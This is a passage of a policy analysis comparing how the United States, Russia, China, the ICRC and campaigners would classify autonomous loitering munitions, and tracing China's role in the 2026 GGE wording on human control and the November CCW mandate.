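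Under the American directive this is an autonomous weapon, because the commander has chosen a type of target rather than a particular one. If the operator had picked out one known radar and sent the munition to destroy it, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. The officials must review this one unless an earlier approval covers it, and they could well approve it. The United States pointed out in 2018 that many states had used weapons that home in on enemy radar signals. It also compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire at the same place. That comparison does not help here, because 400 square kilometres of countryside is not a military objective, so the commander has to rely on the radar's signal. The directive does not forbid a weapon whose link may fail, but it lists jamming as a cause of failure and requires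 designers to limit the consequences.

Russia would probably not call the munition a LAWS. Its definition covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any involvement of the operator, and this weapon is a munition that a person sends. Existing law would apply in any case. Russia would count the limits on target, time and area as human control, and these still apply after the link is lost.

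Whether the munition is "acceptable" under China's scheme depends on its radio link. While the link works, the operator can suspend the attack, so the munition is "acceptable" if it also complies with IHL. Once jamming cuts the link, it is no longer "acceptable", but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. China's scheme has no rule for this case, unless China treats the possibility of jamming as a reason to reject the design from the start.

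The ICRC names military radars among the targets it would allow. It would still ask whether the commander can foresee and limit the weapon's effects anywhere in the area for the full two hours. That may be easy in an empty desert, but if the enemy can park a mobile radar beside a school, the commander may have to choose a smaller area or a shorter search, especially if nobody can reliably recall the weapon.

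Campaigners for meaningful human control would ask much the same thing, namely whether the commander understands the weapon and the place well enough to make a decision about an attack rather than a guess. They might demand tighter limits than the ICRC, but neither has set a figure in hours or square kilometres.

### The same weapon hunting people

Now replace the radio receiver with a camera and software that looks for enemy soldiers. Everything else stays the same.

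| Position | Radars, link working | Radars, link cut | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, after senior review | Yes, if the review accepted the risk | Possible, after a new senior review |
| Russia | Yes, under existing law | Yes, under existing law | Possible, under existing law |
| China | Yes, if lawful | No rule | Yes if lawful and the link works; otherwise no new ban |
| ICRC | Yes, if its effects are foreseeable and limited | Same test, harder to pass | No |
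| Stop Killer Robots | Only with meaningful human control | Same test, harder to pass | No |

For the ICRC and the campaigners, the change of target is enough to rule the weapon out, even with a reliable link or a smaller area. The Pentagon instead requires a new review when a weapon's intended targets differ substantially from those it approved before, and its exemption for defensive systems never covers weapons that attack people. American policy treats people differently from equipment only in who must approve the weapon, not in what the military may do. All five agree that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians would be unlawful to use among civilians.

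China's proposed ban would not cover this weapon even if its software often confused farmers with soldiers and the link had failed. The ban covers only weapons with all five features, and this one does not learn by itself. Using it in that state would break existing law, as Russia would also say. China has asked the GGE to distinguish weapons aimed at people from those aimed at equipment, so it may eventually want stricter rules for weapons aimed at people, but its five features do not include the type of target.

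The choice between "control" and "judgement" makes little difference to the radar-hunting weapon, since all five positions could allow it. They differ on who checks the conditions and whether other states can hold a government to them. The argument over targeting people does affect which weapons would be allowed, and the ICRC can make its case on that point without using the word "control".

China's vocabulary is closer to that of the United States and Russia, since none of the three has adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. But China differs from both on what a treaty should do. The United States opposed new international standards in 2018, and Russia objects to sorting these weapons into "bad" and "good", which is roughly what China did when it proposed its two classes. China shares some ground with the states that want a ban because it is open to a treaty banning one of those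 classes, although its ban would cover neither of the munitions described here.

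## The wording agreed in 2026 and China's part in it

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, and China joined that consensus. By then, "control and human judgement" had replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the compromise phrase in the earlier drafts. The new order separates "human" from "control", as the United States wanted. China tried to narrow the definition of LAWS that week and largely failed. In November the parties agreed to work on an instrument, but not to negotiate a treaty.

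### How "context-appropriate" disappeared

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised during the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 to September 2025. The compromise phrase combined the American "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and "context-appropriate" let the requirement vary between operations. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

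Under the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that the chair had just moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to LAWS. The move made the phrase look more like a new requirement, which some governments feared.

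The United States rejected "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that many delegations thought this wording too weak to protect civilians.

By the last session, which opened on 31 August, the draft referred simply to "human judgment and control". Delegations then argued over the order of the words, according to the machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair had proposed "control and human judgment" because some governments found it unclear to put "human" directly before "control". In the transcript for 1 September, the American delegate says that the group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Portugal replied that the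 new order could suggest control without any human involvement. Egypt feared that governments would treat judgement as an afterthought, and Germany thought the content of the paragraphs mattered more than the word order.

Few delegations regretted the removal of "context-appropriate". The United States had asked for an explanation of the term and now thought it belonged in a separate paragraph on factors such as the operational context. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the loss of the idea of an "appropriate level" of control. It argued that the level should always be the same, namely sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary.

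A harder question was whether one human decision before launch is enough. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined, from an attack's expected effects, that the attack would comply with IHL. Russia wanted to delete that condition, while Ireland wanted to strengthen it by also requiring that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Germany liked most of Ireland's proposal but worried that those last words implied constant supervision.

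If the enemy jammed a loitering munition's radio link, the commander's assessment before launch could still satisfy the chair's wording. Under Ireland's wording, the commander would have to show that something still gave effect to that assessment, perhaps a preset limit on time and area. China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is closer to Ireland's position than to Russia's, but China did not speak in that morning's debate on control. Its silence is weak evidence of its view, because eleven speakers were still waiting when the meeting broke for lunch and delegations did some of their bargaining in closed evening sessions.

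The term "context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped from the agreed text. On 4 September, Turkey referred to "control and human judgment" in a statement about the paragraphs already agreed. The chair used the same words a week later when he presented the adopted report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

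### The list of measures

Control depends on what armies are required to do, whatever states call it, so the draft listed practical measures. These were in paragraph 38 until the chair began deleting earlier paragraphs, and they ended up in paragraph 36. The old paragraph 36 contained the general statement about control and judgement.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | Changes by September 2026 |
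|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command; a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | The chair split this into two measures; the final report omits ethics |
| Operational limits | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; a defined perimeter; military objects only | The chair dropped the perimeter and military-objects rule, then proposed dropping the number of engagements |
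| Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention | The test became whether a change is "material" |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction, or both | Still in the draft on 1 September, over India's objection that it is not always possible |

Egypt called the limit on engagements one of the few safeguards in the draft that anyone could count and verify. The Czech Republic answered that a defensive system facing many incoming threats might have to fire many times within seconds, and that the number alone does not show whether an attack is lawful. Italy added that armies could get around a limit by buying more weapons. These are good objections to a single number for every weapon, but weaker ones to asking a commander to set a number for each mission, which is closer to what the draft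 proposed.

The rule on mission changes raised a similar difficulty. Turkey wanted it to apply only while a weapon was active in an operation, and to let weapons defend themselves and finish their missions when jamming cuts them off. The chair and Germany thought that a weapon should never rewrite its own mission. On 4 September Turkey put on record its reading that the rule does not prevent autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has already authorised.

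The deactivation measure was looser than China's own condition. The artillery round that delegates discussed in 2018 destroys itself if it finds no target, so it could satisfy the December draft, but it fails China's condition.

Governments also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. South Korea, India and the Czech Republic saw it as a set of examples. Ireland said the measures were "not optional", and that if they became only examples, the text would do little more than restate IHL.

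Turkey went further in its statement before adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript. It said it understood that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but the United States and the Czech Republic had also said that week that control and judgement were not separate legal standards. A government that cites the report as creating a new legal duty will therefore meet resistance from several of the states that adopted it.

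### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons to which the other paragraphs apply. In the version that Sari (2026) quotes, a LAWS consists of at least one weapon and the technology linked to it, which together can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon that only causes injury or damages objects also qualifies.

Paragraph 25A, about what people decide in advance, was the difficult part. Its first sentence kept a weapon within the definition even if a person had designed or programmed a set of potential targets, or their characteristics. Its second sentence excluded a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that the second sentence could cancel the first, because armies usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. The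 ICRC gave the example of a commander who sets a weapon to attack tanks in general and lets it select which ones.

Just before the final negotiations on 4 September, the chair recorded how the group understood these sentences. A "specific group" means one that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon picks targets within it, the weapon is a LAWS.

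On this reading, a munition sent to find any enemy radar of a certain type is a LAWS. The artillery round is probably one too if the gunners fire it into an area where tanks might be, but presumably not if they fire it at a column of tanks they have already spotted.

Brazil proposed narrowing the exclusion so that attackers would also have to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. It pointed out that a munition aimed at one specific target might circle for hours or days while the situation around that target changed. Singapore objected that commanders can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them, since the weather and the enemy's actions can be unpredictable.

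### What China asked for

China spoke about paragraph 25 on 31 August and again the next morning. It supported the paragraph's general structure and its exclusion clause. It wanted the scope to be narrow enough to leave out long-established weapons and avoid hampering future technology, but not so narrow that it created loopholes. It then asked for two changes.

China at first wanted to delete the opening sentence of 25A. It called the sentence vague and said it might extend the definition to weapons that involve human intervention, such as missiles. But the next sentence already excluded a missile fired at a target that a person had chosen. The deletion would have mattered more for weapons that choose their own targets within a category, because a government could then have argued that picking the category was enough human intervention. The chair warned that removing such elements would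 "tear apart the text".

China also wanted the paragraph to say that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. It agreed with Russia that lethality was part of the group's mandate. The United States, India and Israel also wanted lethal force in the definition. Norway replied that a design test would limit the text to anti-personnel weapons, and that intent is hard to prove because most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that armies can use in several ways. China's proposal was narrower than its own 2022 paper, in which a weapon was lethal if its payload was sufficient to kill. A munition built to destroy radars could carry such a payload without being designed to kill people.

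China did not get either change. The chair's statement of 4 September still relied on the first sentence of 25A. It also recorded that the definition depended on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose.

On 1 September China objected to a version of Brazil's idea that would have required attackers to determine "the moment of engagement". It said that armies had used passively activated weapons since the First World War and that the operators of such weapons cannot know that moment in advance. The new words would therefore, it argued, bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. If China was thinking of mines, the argument is weak, because someone who lays a mine has not chosen a specific target and so could not use the exclusion. The argument is stronger for a weapon sent after a known target that may take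 time to appear. Japan and Israel also had doubts about the word "moment". As a compromise, China proposed saying that the moment "may also be taken into account" depending on the operational context. Otherwise, it preferred to delete the words.

### Paragraph 25 and China's five features

Paragraph 25 covers a much broader range of weapons than the five features by which China identified an "unacceptable" weapon in 2022. The two share only autonomy, and paragraph 25's test for it is easier to meet because it considers human intervention in identifying, selecting and engaging targets, rather than in the "entire process" of a task. A weapon can be a LAWS under the paragraph even if an operator can stop it, it spares civilians and it does not learn.

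China's five features describe weapons to ban, and paragraph 25 bans nothing, so it is fairer to China to compare them with the draft's prohibitions. The December version prohibited the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, and of LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Either ground was enough, so the draft would prohibit the use of an inherently indiscriminate weapon even if it had a working stop command, whereas China's ban would not cover that weapon.

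The adopted report also contains prohibitions, according to the chair, and China welcomed its adoption. China probably gave up little by accepting them, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks. But it has now joined a consensus on a text that does not require a weapon to meet every criterion on China's list before it is banned.

### What remains of the life cycle

China has recommended human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle since 2021. The December draft called for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" and said that states must take its rules into account in design, development and use. It did not use the phrase "human-machine interaction". Its closest wording was a recommendation for "understandable human-machine interfaces", meaning the screens and controls that operators use.

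Much of this did not reach the final report. Human Rights Watch found that the adopted version removes references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that it now refers only to IHL rather than to international law as a whole. The chair described the legal basis slightly differently, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble that the United States had suggested. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", and did not mention China.

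Some of the cuts came very late. The United Nations transcript for 3 September shows that the chair kept the terms about predictability and the others because many delegations valued them, and added explanations. The report the group adopted did not include those terms. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

On 3 September the chair himself had removed another paragraph, about manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some governments would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Without that paragraph, the prohibitions mainly cover use. In 2018 China had offered to ban only use, but nothing in that week's open debate shows that it asked for this deletion.

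A reduced version of the life-cycle approach remains. Paragraph 37 still covers legal reviews of weapons. The chair also told the preparatory meeting that the report includes measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle", and a requirement that people can understand how LAWS will behave in different circumstances. That requirement partly covers predictability, since nobody can foresee the effects of an erratic weapon. It is less of a substitute for traceability, which investigators need to reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did after an unlawful attack.

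Losing the references to design matters because an operator can switch off a weapon only if an engineer has built in a way to do so, and it is too late to add one when a commander is choosing limits for a mission. A legal review could catch the omission, but each state conducts its own. Although China's 2022 paper is more explicit than the adopted report about interaction before deployment, it leaves the measures to each country and so would not provide a common standard.

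### The November conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. China was not among the 39 parties for which Brazil spoke on 31 August, calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

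At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". China said it supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW, and hoped that the conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate". It did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

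Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for a binding treaty, which they wanted states to negotiate within a year, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference began with a quarrel over the rights of observers, described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak.

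The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed early on 21 November, after an all-night session. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument could become a binding protocol or something weaker, and a later meeting would have to agree on which.

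The GGE's previous mandate was only for "elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself. But it does not commit any government to accept legal obligations at the end of the process. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the 2026 wording "an empty agreement", which is a little too harsh given the change in the mandate.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome, not China. But the outcome is compatible with China's request in September for further work within the CCW on terms that everyone could accept. It also gives China another chance to narrow the definition, because paragraph 25 allows for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of weapon.
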